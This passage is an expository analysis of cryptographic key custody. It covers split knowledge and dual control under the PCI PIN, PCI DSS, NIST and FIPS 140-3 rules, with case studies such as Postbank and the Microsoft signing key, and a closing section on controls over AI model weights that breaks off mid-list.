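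This makes it harder to follow NIST's advice about rotating duties. The company can bring in new people, but its existing 2-of-3 custodians can't swap shares. Instead, it can replace the key, or it can split the same key again with a new random slope and destroy the old shares. An old share and a new one lie on different lines, so together they reveal nothing about the key.

### Requirement 8-2 counts shares, not people

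Requirement 8-2 limits how much of a key one person may have access to during conveyance, and 13-8 repeats the limit for loading. The main sentence is badly worded. It bars a person with one share from having access to other shares that are "sufficient to form the necessary threshold". Read literally, this applies only if the other shares reach the threshold without the first one. A custodian of one XOR component could then have access to the second, because that component isn't enough to form the key by itself.

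The note under the rule excludes that reading, because it bars any one person from having access to enough shares or components to form the key alone. In the Council's example, any three shares rebuild the key, so one person may have access to no more than two. In general, if m shares are needed to rebuild the key, one person may have access to up to m−1. NIST's rule on transit lacks this limit.

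A person who holds two shares of a 3-of-5 key needs only one colleague to rebuild it. The Council accepts this. In its example for 21-2.4, the first custodian has shares A and B, and a second custodian has share C. According to the copy of the requirements on the site Securitm, the second custodian's participation ensures "that dual control is maintained".

If one person may hold up to m−1 shares, raising the threshold m does not increase the minimum number of people needed, because a second person can always supply the last share.

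| Scheme | Most shares one person may hold | Fewest people who can rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|
| Two XOR components | 1 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 shares | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 shares | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 shares | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a company splits a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and gives two shares each to two employees and one to a third. No employee can rebuild the key alone, but any two can, because every pair has at least three shares. The company could truthfully record a 3-of-5 threshold, even though in practice only two of the three employees are needed.

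Holding two shares also makes a lost envelope more serious. If five people each hold one share of a 3-of-5 key and one of them secretly opens a colleague's envelope, that person knows two shares and still can't rebuild the key. A custodian who already holds two shares could rebuild it after opening one envelope. Under 9-2, the company would then have to replace the key and everything encrypted under it.

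None of this breaks the Council's rules, which aim for dual control, which takes two people. An organisation that wants three people to take part needs to give each share to a different holder, and to treat a person as still holding any share they held in the past or can reach as a backup holder.

An organisation can allow some people more shares and still guarantee a larger quorum. If each person may hold at most c shares, and the organisation wants at least p people to take part, any p−1 people must fall short of the threshold:

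(p−1) × c ≤ m−1.

For a 5-of-9 key and a minimum of three people, this becomes 2c ≤ 4, so nobody may hold more than two shares. For a 3-of-5 key and the same minimum, it becomes 2c ≤ 2, so nobody may hold more than one.

The Council's definitions of both rules have also become less specific about people, and now refer to "entities". *PCI Requirement 3.6.6* (Bartels, 2017) quotes an older definition of split knowledge from the card industry's data security standard, in which two or more people have components and "each person knows only their own key component". The older wording suits a rule about human custodians better, but it doesn't settle the 3-of-5 problem either, because both of a custodian's shares could count as "their own".

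### The shorter rule in the data security standard

The PIN requirements cover the keys that protect PINs, while PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, covers the wider systems that store, process or transmit account data. Under PCI DSS Requirement 3.7.6, a company whose staff manually handle cleartext keys must use split knowledge and dual control. If an HSM generates a key internally and exports it only in encrypted form, no employee handles a cleartext key, so 3.7.6 doesn't apply.

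The copy on WithPCI includes an objective: "Cleartext secret or private keys cannot be known by anyone." It also rules out one person carrying out operations involving cleartext keys. This wording matters because PCI DSS lets some companies meet a requirement with a control of their own design if they can show that it achieves the objective.

The first part of the objective is stricter than split knowledge. If two custodians follow the procedure and then show each other their components, each knows the whole key, and the company has not met the objective. An assessor cannot inspect what the custodians remember, so the evidence has to come from the procedure, the logs and the design of the equipment. The objective is useful to rule-writers as a statement of purpose, but no one can audit it without specific requirements, such as those on bags and couriers.

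Requirement 3.7.6 also prohibits simply cutting a key in two. The PIN requirements prohibit this in 12-4, giving the example of joining two halves of eight hexadecimal characters each to make a 16-character key. For generating shares, the data security standard refers to ISO 19592, the international standard on secret sharing, or an equivalent.

The rule's scope narrowed slightly between versions 4.0 and 4.0.1. The scope note in version 4.0, as reproduced by Securitm, covered manual key management and cases "where key management is not controlled by the encryption product". Version 4.0.1 mentions only manual operations. If an administrator's script moves cleartext keys between two systems, the company could now argue more easily that the rule doesn't apply because the operation isn't manual. Applying the rule would still serve its objective, because the administrator who controls the script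 could read the keys. A rule for a highly automated organisation should cover anyone who can obtain a cleartext key, whether or not they type it in.

### Older standards behind the rules, and the new one

The Council based the PIN requirements on existing banking standards. The US standard ANSI X9.24 has three parts on managing keys in retail finance, which cover symmetric techniques, the use of public-key methods to distribute symmetric keys, and a method that gives each transaction its own key. The PIN requirements refer to ISO 11568, the international standard on managing keys in retail banking, for checking that a key is authentic (15-1) and for deriving different keys for different terminals (20-3). ISO (2023) has since published a new edition of ISO 11568, so a company that works from version 3.1 of the PIN requirements needs to check which edition its assessor expects.

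The industry has also been trying to reduce the handling of cleartext keys. When version 3.0 of the PIN requirements came out in 2018, ATM Marketplace reported that the PCI Security Standards Council would phase out loading cleartext keys into secure devices and allow only encrypted loading. The Council later delayed by three years the dates in Requirement 32-9, which applies the change to key-injection facilities, and limited the requirement to newer types of terminal. As companies switch to encrypted loading, they will need the rules on paper components less often, but someone will still have to control the keys used to encrypt the others.

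The PCI Security Standards Council's new standard, Key Management Operations (KMO), brings together the rules for different kinds of payment key. According to the Council's *PCI Security Standards Overview*, it covers the whole life of a key, from generation and conveyance to archive, retirement and destruction. The Council's *Read Me First* (2025), a guide for reviewers of the second draft, sets out the aim for version 1.0, which was to include the operational rules from the PIN requirements and the standard on encrypting card data between the shop and the processor. The draft programme also covered companies that run HSMs for several customers, and services that sign software for payment devices.

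The final version appeared in September 2026. usd expects assessors to examine separate responsibilities more explicitly and to pay more attention to replacing and destroying keys. It also expects that cloud providers and their customers will have to show who is responsible for each part of key management. This would help with a problem in the cloud HSMs described earlier, where the provider runs the device but the customer chooses the quorum members. usd's account doesn't mention changes to the definitions of split knowledge and dual control, or to the number of shares one person may hold.

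The two accounts differ on whether KMO replaces the PIN requirements. In the draft guide, the Council intended KMO to replace them eventually, after an overlap likely to last at least a year. usd writes that KMO does not replace them. Both can be right if usd is describing the position in October 2026 and the Council was describing its longer-term plan. For now, a company that processes PINs has to follow the PIN requirements, including 8-2.

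## Who checks compliance and who can enforce it

Card brands such as Visa make payment processors follow the PIN requirements. NIST's key-management guidance gets its force from US government policy, and FIPS 140-3 mostly from the rules on what federal agencies may buy. None of the three is a law that applies to companies in general.

| | NIST key-management guidance | FIPS 140-3 | PCI PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
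| Who must comply | Federal agencies, and contractors whose contracts require it | Vendors who want to sell encryption to federal agencies | Companies that process card PINs |
| Who checks | The agency's own assessors and its inspector general | An accredited laboratory, then a US-Canadian programme | A qualified assessor |
| What they examine | Documents, staff and mechanisms in a sample of systems | Documents, source code and the module itself | Documents, staff, demonstrations, devices and logs |
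| How often | Every year for the agency as a whole | Once for each version, with a certificate that lasts five years | Every two years |
| What follows a failure | A weakness to fix or a risk to accept | No certificate | A report of non-compliance, and possible charges from card brands |

### NIST guidance

FIPS 140-3 is a federal standard, and agencies can't waive it. Special Publications such as SP 800-57, NIST's key-management guide, are guidelines, which agencies follow because the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires them to in Circular A-130. An agency generally has a year after publication to make an existing system comply. When NIST finishes Revision 6 of SP 800-57, the one-year deadline will apply only to the new or changed material.

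NIST doesn't certify organisations against SP 800-57. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's security every year and tests a representative subset of its systems, so a system that holds important keys may go untested in a given year.

NIST publishes procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53 in a companion guide, SP 800-53A. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms. To assess dual authorization, they could read the list of commands that need two approvals, ask administrators how they approve those commands, and have one administrator try to run a listed command alone.

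If the command runs, the agency normally records the weakness and a date for fixing it. The agency faces no fine, but the official responsible for the system can either accept the risk until then or refuse to let the system operate.

A contract can require a private company to follow SP 800-57, and a government contractor that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get paid can face a civil suit. A company without such a contract can say it follows the guidance, but nobody will check unless it hires an auditor or a customer insists on one.

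### Module validation

A vendor who wants a FIPS 140-3 certificate for a cryptographic module hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory reviews the module's documents and source code, tests the module, and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers then check the laboratory's work, which matters because the vendor pays the laboratory.

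According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the review begins only after the laboratory pays a fee and a reviewer is available. The reviewers may then send questions back, so the laboratory or the vendor can also be responsible for a delay. If the module fails a requirement, the vendor can correct it and have it retested, but gets no certificate until it passes. NIST's *Modules In Process* includes a disclaimer that being on the list doesn't guarantee validation.

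The certificate is valuable because federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. It explains that a validated module goes on the active list for five years, during which agencies can buy it for new and existing systems. Nobody from the programme visits the buyer during those years to check how staff have set up the HSM.

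Validation has been slow. NIST acknowledged "a significant backlog" in June 2022. By early 2024 only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, and the validation programme began allowing provisional validation for modules submitted before that year.

In a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) reported that provisional certificates had not shortened the wait much. Lawlor estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people, and said it aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

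| Date | Modules in process at the programme | Modules in laboratory testing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | 243 | Lawlor |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 | FedRAMP |

FedRAMP's official figures show about a fifth more modules in process than Lawlor had reported ten months earlier. The increase doesn't prove that the programme missed its target, because the count can include modules that reviewers are already working on. Both counts may also be too low, since vendors and laboratories choose whether to list a module.

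Estimates of the wait come from outside the programme, and they differ. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an undated analysis from before the September 2026 deadline, estimated that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs over $200,000, with almost two years before a review can begin. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), written for a vendor in May 2026, said the programme had spent the past year working to reduce the backlog.

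A rule that sets a deadline for using validated HSMs should allow for validation taking a year or more. It should also cover firmware updates. If a vendor fixes a flaw in an HSM's firmware, the new version needs validating too, and until that happens owners may have to choose between the validated version that has the flaw and the fixed version that isn't yet validated.

### Card industry assessments

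The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the PIN requirements and approves devices, but leaves enforcement to the card brands. Each brand sets its own compliance programme and dates. It can also decide which devices companies may use and when they must retire them. If a requirement conflicts with local law, the law applies.

Qualified PIN Assessors check compliance. PCI SSC's *Qualified PIN Assessor (QPA) Qualification* recommends the role for people with at least three years' experience in fields such as cryptography, key management or security auditing. Candidates take a course and must score at least 75 per cent on a 60-question multiple-choice exam. Assessors requalify every year.

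An assessor confirms which parts of the company the assessment covers, and may examine a sample of its staff, sites and systems. If the company can't meet a requirement as written, the assessor judges whether a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control, is good enough. The assessor then writes a report on compliance for the card brands and the banks that handle merchants' card payments. A company that fails can fix the problem and have a follow-up assessment.

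Assessments normally take place every two years. Visa told companies to change both the assessment firm and the individual assessor after two consecutive reviews of a site, unless Visa approved otherwise. This would normally stop one assessor from reviewing the same site for more than about four years.

Visa has since decided to end its PIN compliance programme. According to Visa's *PIN Security*, companies must still comply and remain liable for fees and other charges if a violation leads to the loss of account data with PINs. Visa's enforcement therefore relies more on charging companies after a theft. If a processor lets one employee load keys alone and nothing goes wrong, Visa may never find out, although another brand, a bank or a customer could still require an assessment.

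Customers can also check a public list. Coalfire's *PCI Data Security Standard Big News* describes a voluntary PCI SSC listing for PIN service providers, which costs $2,500 a year. A provider can pass an assessment without joining, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it failed.

Assessors outside government also rely on FIPS certificates. For facilities that inject keys into terminals, test procedure 1-3, as reproduced by Securitm, requires the assessor to look up every model of HSM. Each must be on NIST's list at Level 3 or higher, or on the PCI SSC's list of approved HSMs. A FIPS 140-2 certificate qualifies if it has "a valid listing number", but the procedure does not specify whether a certificate on NIST's historical list still counts. NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to that list in September 2026, so this omission could determine whether an older HSM passes.

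### How an assessor tests dual control

Under Requirement 12-1 of the PIN standard, companies must use dual control and split knowledge when they load a key from components. The standard divides the requirement into six checks, and the last column of the table gives an example of a failure for each.

| Check | What the assessor does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12-1.a | Uses the company's list of keys to find those loaded from components, and reads the written procedure for each type | The procedure for one type of key lets a single employee load it |
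| 12-1.b | Asks staff how many components each key has, how long they are and how the device combines them | Staff describe two 64-bit components for a 128-bit key |
| 12-1.c | Watches a walk-through or demonstration for each type of key, and compares it with the documents and interviews | The manual requires three components, but the custodians use two |
| 12-1.d | Verifies that the designated custodians enter the individual components | One custodian hands over a component for a colleague to type |
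| 12-1.e | Makes sure that staff can reach and use key-loading devices only under dual control | One employee knows both passwords for a device |
| 12-1.f | Looks for recorded keys in places such as HSM start-up documents, disaster-recovery plans and a sample of cash machines | A recovery manual has a component printed in it |

The assessor can use the questions about length as a simple way to detect a badly split key, because noticing that a component is too short doesn't require following the proof of secrecy.

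Companies find it harder to pass an assessment on paperwork alone when the assessor compares their manuals with interviews and a demonstration. A manual may describe a procedure that staff abandoned years ago, and a manager may say only what they want the assessor to hear. A demonstration shows whether the custodians can carry out the procedure and whether the equipment enforces it.

The custodians know that the assessor is watching. A bank may load its most important key only once in several years, so the assessor may see a rehearsal with a test key. To find out what happened when the real key was last loaded, the assessor has to use the loading logs and the numbers on the tamper-evident bags.

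In the PIN standard, "must" and "shall" mark mandatory requirements, while "should" marks a best practice. If requirement 12-1 used "should", an assessor could recommend a second custodian but couldn't fail a company for not having one.

### Prescribed and customised methods

Under PCI DSS, a company can meet most requirements in either of two ways. With the defined approach, it does what the requirement prescribes and the assessor follows the published test procedure. With the customised approach, it designs its own control and must show that the control achieves the requirement's stated objective.

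The defined test for Requirement 3.7.6, on handling cleartext keys manually, is much shorter than the test for 12-1. The assessor checks that the written procedures require split knowledge and dual control, then interviews staff, observes the process, or does both. An assessor could therefore pass a company without seeing anyone load a key.

Suppose a company has an old device that accepts only a whole key through a cable. It builds a sealed unit that copies the key from an HSM to the old device without displaying it, and lets one employee operate the unit. Nobody learns the key, but the arrangement fails the objective for 3.7.6, which also rules out one person carrying out the operation alone. If the unit worked only after two people logged in, the arrangement could meet the objective without splitting the key into components.

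To use the customised approach, the company has to document the control, analyse the risk at least once a year, test that the control works, and give the evidence to the assessor. The assessor then designs tests for the control. For the sealed unit, the assessor might try to operate it with only one login, look for a way to read the key from its memory, and check who can change its software.

The customised approach is useful when technology changes faster than a standard. It depends heavily on the assessor, because two assessors might design tests of very different difficulty for the same unit. PCI DSS doesn't allow it for companies that assess themselves with a questionnaire, or for a few requirements such as the ban on keeping certain card data after authorisation.

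A compensating control belongs to the defined approach, and a company may use one only if a genuine technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. The customised approach does not require such a constraint.

The PIN standard has no equivalent set of objectives for customised controls. Its technical reference allows other methods if they provide "at least the same level of security", so the assessor has to compare the security of different methods with less guidance on how to do so.

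### Where KMO stands

The disagreement over whether KMO will replace PCI PIN arises partly because the name "PCI PIN" refers to both a set of requirements and a programme for assessing companies against them. In its draft guide, the PCI Security Standards Council planned to replace only the requirements and keep the programme, which would then refer to KMO. *How the PCI SSC Standards Work Together* (Jamieson, 2024) described a similar plan, in which the PIN listing programme would become a general one for key management.

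In October 2026 the PCI SSC website listed both KMO and PIN Security among its standards. The Council expected the two to overlap for at least a year, which would keep the PIN requirements in place until at least September 2027.

According to usd, companies could not yet get a formal KMO certification on 9 October 2026, and the Council had not published reporting templates. A week later, the Council's website had entries for KMO assessors and their training. Its menu of approved products and services included a list of PIN service providers but no list for KMO. The Council was preparing assessors, but its website did not show that any company had completed an assessment.

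New PIN assessors will still be needed in 2027. PCI SSC's *Instructor-led Training Schedule* lists classes for them in February and August that year. It lists no KMO classes, but it leaves out self-paced courses.

Under the draft KMO programme, companies would have a full reassessment every three years instead of every two, with a lighter check each year. The Council planned to move the PIN programme to the same cycle. If a company then replaced all its custodians soon after an on-site assessment, almost three years could pass before an assessor watched the new ones load a key, unless the annual check included a demonstration.

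## Recorded failures, and whether a second person helps

Organisations that lose control of a key seldom publish the details. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, compared cryptography with aviation, where several bodies investigate a crash and pilots learn from the findings. He wrote that cryptography had almost no public feedback of this kind. The best-documented failures come from banks and one cloud provider, and they include cases where staff broke a custody rule as well as cases where such a rule would have made little difference.

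### A whole key outside protected hardware

Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's Post Office, pays social grants to millions of people. In June 2020 the Sunday Times reported in *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* that someone had printed the bank's master key in cleartext at its old data centre in Pretoria. The bank had to replace about 12 million cards at a cost of R1 billion, or roughly US$60 million.

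Later accounts agree on the number of cards but disagree about how and when the key got out. FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* repeats the newspaper's story, which drew on a leaked internal audit. The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020) adds an earlier exposure during a data-centre move. Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, gives a different version.

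| | Press reports | Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| How the key got out | Employees printed it on paper | Someone copied it from a laptop to a memory stick, and a stick went missing |
| When | December 2018, with a possible exposure in July 2018 | December 2017 |
| Fraudulent transactions | About 25,000, between March and December 2019 | 56,000, between March 2018 and December 2019 |
| Amount stolen | About US$3.35 million | R56 million (about US$3.4 million) |

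The number of cards, the cost and the amount stolen are therefore fairly certain, but the date is not. In either account, the bank spent about 18 times as much replacing cards as the thieves stole.

In both versions, a whole cleartext key existed outside a secure device, which Requirement 21-1 of the payment industry's PIN standard forbids. A two-person rule at the printer might not have stopped the theft, because FinTech Futures describes a group of employees, any two of whom could have satisfied the rule. An HSM that exported the key only in encrypted form would have been a stronger barrier.

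In Anderson's version, bank staff were supposed to destroy the copies of the key in front of witnesses, but one memory stick got lost, and the chief executive also had a copy. Witnesses can confirm only the destruction of the copies brought to them, so they need a record of every copy made to know whether any are missing.

### Custodians who gave their components away

In 1992 Anderson investigated cash-machine fraud for customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they denied making. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed statements from victims and searched the literature. His survey is good evidence of how key custody fails, but not of how often, because he started from disputed cases and worked for one side.

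The designers of cash-machine security intended systematic fraud to require collusion between at least two bank staff, but Anderson concluded that most banks had apparently not achieved this. The system relied on two officials carrying two printed key components to each machine and typing them in separately. *Banking and Bookkeeping* reports that most branch managers gave both components to the maintenance engineer, because they thought using a keyboard was beneath them and disliked standing around while the engineer worked.

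An engineer who read both components knew the whole key, no matter how well the bank had split it. The PIN standard now requires the designated custodians to enter their own components.

At another bank, staff gave a maintenance engineer both of the memory chips that held the HSM's master keys. The bank had a dual control procedure, but its staff had changed since anyone last used the chips, and nobody remembered what to do. A bank that loads its top key only once every few years could easily have the same problem. Regular rehearsals with a test key would help, as would a written procedure that new custodians have to demonstrate.

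A third bank wanted to create a key to share with Visa, but none of its terminals worked with its HSM, so a contractor lent it a laptop. Internal auditors and senior managers attended and created the key, but none of them realised that the laptop could record everything that passed through it. The contractor kept the recording and later used it to obtain the bank's PIN key, though he told Anderson that he did it only for fun and stole nothing.

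More people took part in that ceremony than any of the standards requires. The PIN standard now prohibits the equipment they used, because key components may not pass through an ordinary computer's memory. The US military's rule on two-person integrity addresses the other part of the problem by requiring each person to be able to recognise an incorrect procedure.

Only two of the problems Anderson listed with encryption products and their keys had led to losses, so bank managers who gave away their key components had little reason to stop.

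### Command sets that one person could exploit

Even when custodians follow every procedure, the protection still depends on the HSM's software. Bond and Anderson (2001) reported in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that combinations of valid commands could break the security policy the designer intended. On some HSMs of the period, one person could bypass controls meant to require two.

According to Steel (2014), in *Hardware Security Modules*, IBM responded by recommending a two-officer procedure for importing keys, fewer commands for each security officer, and extra procedural checks. Limiting each officer's commands is the recommendation to adopt as a general rule, because requiring a quorum for exports may leave other routes to the same key open.

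### The Microsoft signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it so that its other systems will accept it. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for another person's account without knowing the password. The US government's inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

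Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group obtained the key. In one, an insider stole it during its creation. Split knowledge and dual control are designed for this threat and might have prevented such a theft. In Microsoft's leading hypothesis, operational errors let key material leave the secure signing system, and the group then used an engineer's compromised account to find it in a debugging environment. Microsoft has found no copy of the key in that environment. If this hypothesis is right, nobody asked to export the key, so a second custodian would have had no export request to refuse.

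The failures that the Board could establish mostly concerned how long the key lasted and where it worked:

- Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021 but left it active.
- Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process.
- Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys.
- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for government and business accounts too.

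If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the group couldn't have used it in 2023, regardless of how they obtained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended replacing keys automatically and often, such as monthly. It also recommended isolated storage, using HSMs where feasible, though it accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales.

Manual custody can discourage frequent key replacement. If every new key requires several custodians and risks downtime, staff have a reason to put it off, as Microsoft's did. Automation removes that reason, but the people who control the automation then need supervision.

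Microsoft also lacked the logs to work out what had happened. The Board wants cloud providers to log all access to private keys and keep the logs while the key is active and for at least two years afterward. By comparison, the PIN standard requires camera recordings to be kept for at least 45 days.

### What independence is worth

A second custodian is valuable only if that person might refuse when the first would misuse the key. The chance that both would misuse it is

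P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that the first would).

Suppose each custodian has a 0.01 probability of misusing the key in a given year. If the two act independently, the probability that both would misuse it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the second always does what the first does, that probability is 0.01, the same as with one custodian.

| Chance that the second would misuse the key, given that the first would | Chance that both would | Expected cases among 10,000 pairs |
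|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 0.01 | 100 |

The figure of 0.01 is a rough guess at the risk. Anderson reports that banks in the English-speaking world used to dismiss about 1 per cent of their staff each year, typically for minor embezzlement. Stealing a master key is a much more serious crime than taking cash from a till, so fewer people might attempt it, but the reward is larger, and banks never found a reliable way to predict which employees would turn dishonest.

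A rare shared cause can account for nearly all of the remaining risk. Suppose that one pair in 200 has a manager who would order both custodians to misuse the key, and that both would obey. All other pairs are independent. The total risk is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051.

About 98 per cent of the total comes from the manager. Adding a third custodian under the same manager reduces the total only from about 0.0051 to 0.0050. Moving one of the original two custodians to a different department could reduce it far more.

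The size of the group also matters. A 2-of-5 quorum has ten possible pairs, so the chance that at least two of the five independent members would misuse the key is about 0.001, ten times the chance for a single pair.

The independent calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out the risk two dishonest custodians take in finding each other. They have to discover that they can trust each other, and an employee who sounds out the wrong colleague may get reported.

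### Experiments on bribery

Economists have run laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a piece of business. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied it to the side offering the bribe in a bribery game. The rule made no difference when participants played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly.

In another laboratory experiment, introducing the four-eyes principle into a standard corruption game increased corrupt behaviour. The researchers analysed team members' messages and found that the desire for individual profit dominated the discussions and crowded out altruistic arguments.

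This result suggests that full dependence may not be the worst case. In the calculation above, a pair can never be more dangerous than one custodian, because each person's probability of breaking the rule stays at 0.01. If talking to a colleague makes both people more willing to break it, that probability rises, and the pair could be more dangerous than either person alone.

In these games, as in a conspiracy between custodians, two people can profit by agreeing to do something wrong. However, laboratory participants don't risk prison or their careers. Every participant also has to consider a bribe, whereas most custodians are never offered one. A real custodian can refuse a persuasive colleague's request for a component and then report the colleague. The experiments are a reason to doubt that two people automatically behave better than one, but they don't provide a number for the table.

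The difference between one round and many is harder to apply to key custodians. An outsider who wants a valuable key might need to bribe them only once, as in the single game, but they may have worked together for years, as in the repeated game.

### Double-checking medicines

To catch honest mistakes, hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The closest equivalent in key custody is a second person who checks that a key is going into the right device, or that an export request names the right recipient.

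*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If nothing else differed, the second check removed about 29 per cent of the errors. A second nurse who caught nine in ten of the errors left after single-checking would have reduced the rate to about 0.3 per 1,000. The investigators questioned whether such a small improvement mattered clinically.

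*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports an effect of similar size, with double-checking associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses. Staff double-checked 260 prescriptions, of which 11 had omitted doses. But the paper also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review either lacked a definition of independent checking or included no investigation of whether nurses had done it.

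One hospital in Victoria, Australia, let a single nurse check medicines that had previously required two. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four recorded errors in seven months of single-checking, against five in the same months of the previous year. These counts are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

The other, *Medical error in neonatal units*, surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. Among the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every medicine, 8 reported at least five errors a year. Among the 24 with no second check, 9 did, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 35 that checked only high-risk medicines, 24 did. Selective checking may not have caused this higher figure, because units that have had many errors, or are better at recording them, may be more likely to introduce such checks.

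The way nurses carry out the check may explain some of the weak results. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, some checks are independent, while in others the second nurse only confirms what the first has suggested. Both kinds of check can produce the same record. Nurses also skip or rush checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or have no colleague available.

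An HSM's log of two approvals has the same limitation. If the first approver messages a colleague "key export for the Dublin site, please approve", the colleague may look only for the word "Dublin". The check is more independent if the second approver opens the original request, looks up the authorised recipient separately and compares the two. The medical evidence suggests it would be unwise to assume that even this catches nearly every mistake.

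### What makes two people act as one

Friendly cooperation may be a more common problem than bribery. *How many Security Officers? (reloaded)*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, recounts Anderson's view that the real danger is that officers help each other. One might offer to finish setting up the key-loading computer so that a colleague can go home and pack for a trip. If the colleague accepts, the first officer is left alone with the equipment.

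According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, controls fail when helpful subordinates or authoritarian managers bypass them to finish their work. Staff will spend only limited time on security procedures that slow them down. A custodian who approves several harmless requests a day may stop reading them. A junior custodian may also find it hard to refuse a request from the person who decides their pay.

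One person can sometimes supply both approvals. A system administrator can create two fictitious users and have them approve the same payment. An outsider can infect two clerks' computers, which is easier than corrupting two clerks, especially if both machines run the same software with the same flaws. In February 2016 North Korean agents took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, apparently after using malware to steal staff credentials. Banks usually have three employees enter, check and authorise such a payment.

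Robbers can also coerce both people at once. Pedersen (2017) describes two cases in the UK in *Two-Person Control*. In 1983 an employee at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow told robbers which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. The robbers threatened to burn both guards and left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held the family of a Northern Bank official and the wife of his supervisor. Both men had keys to the vault, and they let the gang take £26.5 million.

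The standards have an answer to most of these weaknesses, though each leaves a gap.

| What makes the two people dependent | Clause or control meant to answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A shared manager | PIN Requirement 25-1 bars enough custodians to form a key from all reporting directly to the same person | Small organisations have an exception, and a senior executive may still have authority over everyone |
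| Colleagues who do each other's part | PIN Requirement 12-1 makes the designated custodians enter their own components | An assessor sees only a sample or a demonstration |
| Routine approval | NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approvers, and two-person integrity requires each person to be able to spot a wrong act | A competent approver may still not pay attention |
| One administrator of both accounts | NIST's CM-5(4) requires two people to approve the configuration changes that the organisation lists | The organisation may leave user accounts off the list |
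| The same malware on both computers | FIPS 140-3 requires a trusted channel for cleartext components at Levels 3 and 4 | The requirement doesn't cover ordinary approvals |
| Coercion of both people | Some HSMs can impose a minimum delay before approval | A gang may be willing to wait |

Keeping the custodians' names secret would make coercion harder, but the insider at Brink's-Mat already knew them. Choosing custodians at different sites would probably help more, because the gang would have to hold people in two places at once.

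People who design key ceremonies disagree about whether to add a third custodian. The Light Blue Touchpaper post favours three, because a corrupt officer would have to deceive or recruit two colleagues. A commenter adds that if someone publishes one of two components, the other custodian knows the whole key, whereas with three components the key stays secret. Another commenter prefers two, because each of three officers may assume that one of the others is checking, and if two of them do, a dishonest third can compromise the key alone.

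The post also attributes banks' frequent use of three components to older equipment, which accepted DES keys and components only if each byte had an odd number of 1s. XORing two such components gives bytes with an even number of 1s, while XORing three gives an odd number again. Three was therefore the smallest number of components that worked without adjusting the result. An organisation that adopts three components should have a better reason, such as protection against the leak of one component.

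Anderson often prefers to divide a process between departments, so that each employee does a different part and later steps expose earlier fraud. Many banks also make staff take a week or two of holiday each year, with no access to buildings or computers, so that somebody else does their work. These methods suit payments, because accounts that fail to balance can reveal a theft within a day or two, and the bank may recover the money. When a key is copied, detection may come late and recovery is difficult. For cases like this, Anderson recommends putting more effort into prevention, perhaps with dual control.

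## What AI developers and lawmakers already require for model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights of its most capable models. This rule resembles dual control, but Anthropic's published security controls include no similar rule for the keys that encrypt the weights. European and Californian rules mostly let developers choose their own controls. A draft standard for the most valuable models goes further and combines dual authorization with two-person integrity, the military rule that no one may be alone with protected material.

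Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and keeps the key-encrypting key in an HSM. A rule-writer could ask for any of five things:

- split knowledge, so that no employee knows the whole key
- dual control, so that exporting or restoring the key takes two people
- approval by a colleague before an employee can open the weights
- encryption, with no rule about who controls the keys
- an outcome, such as a low risk of theft.

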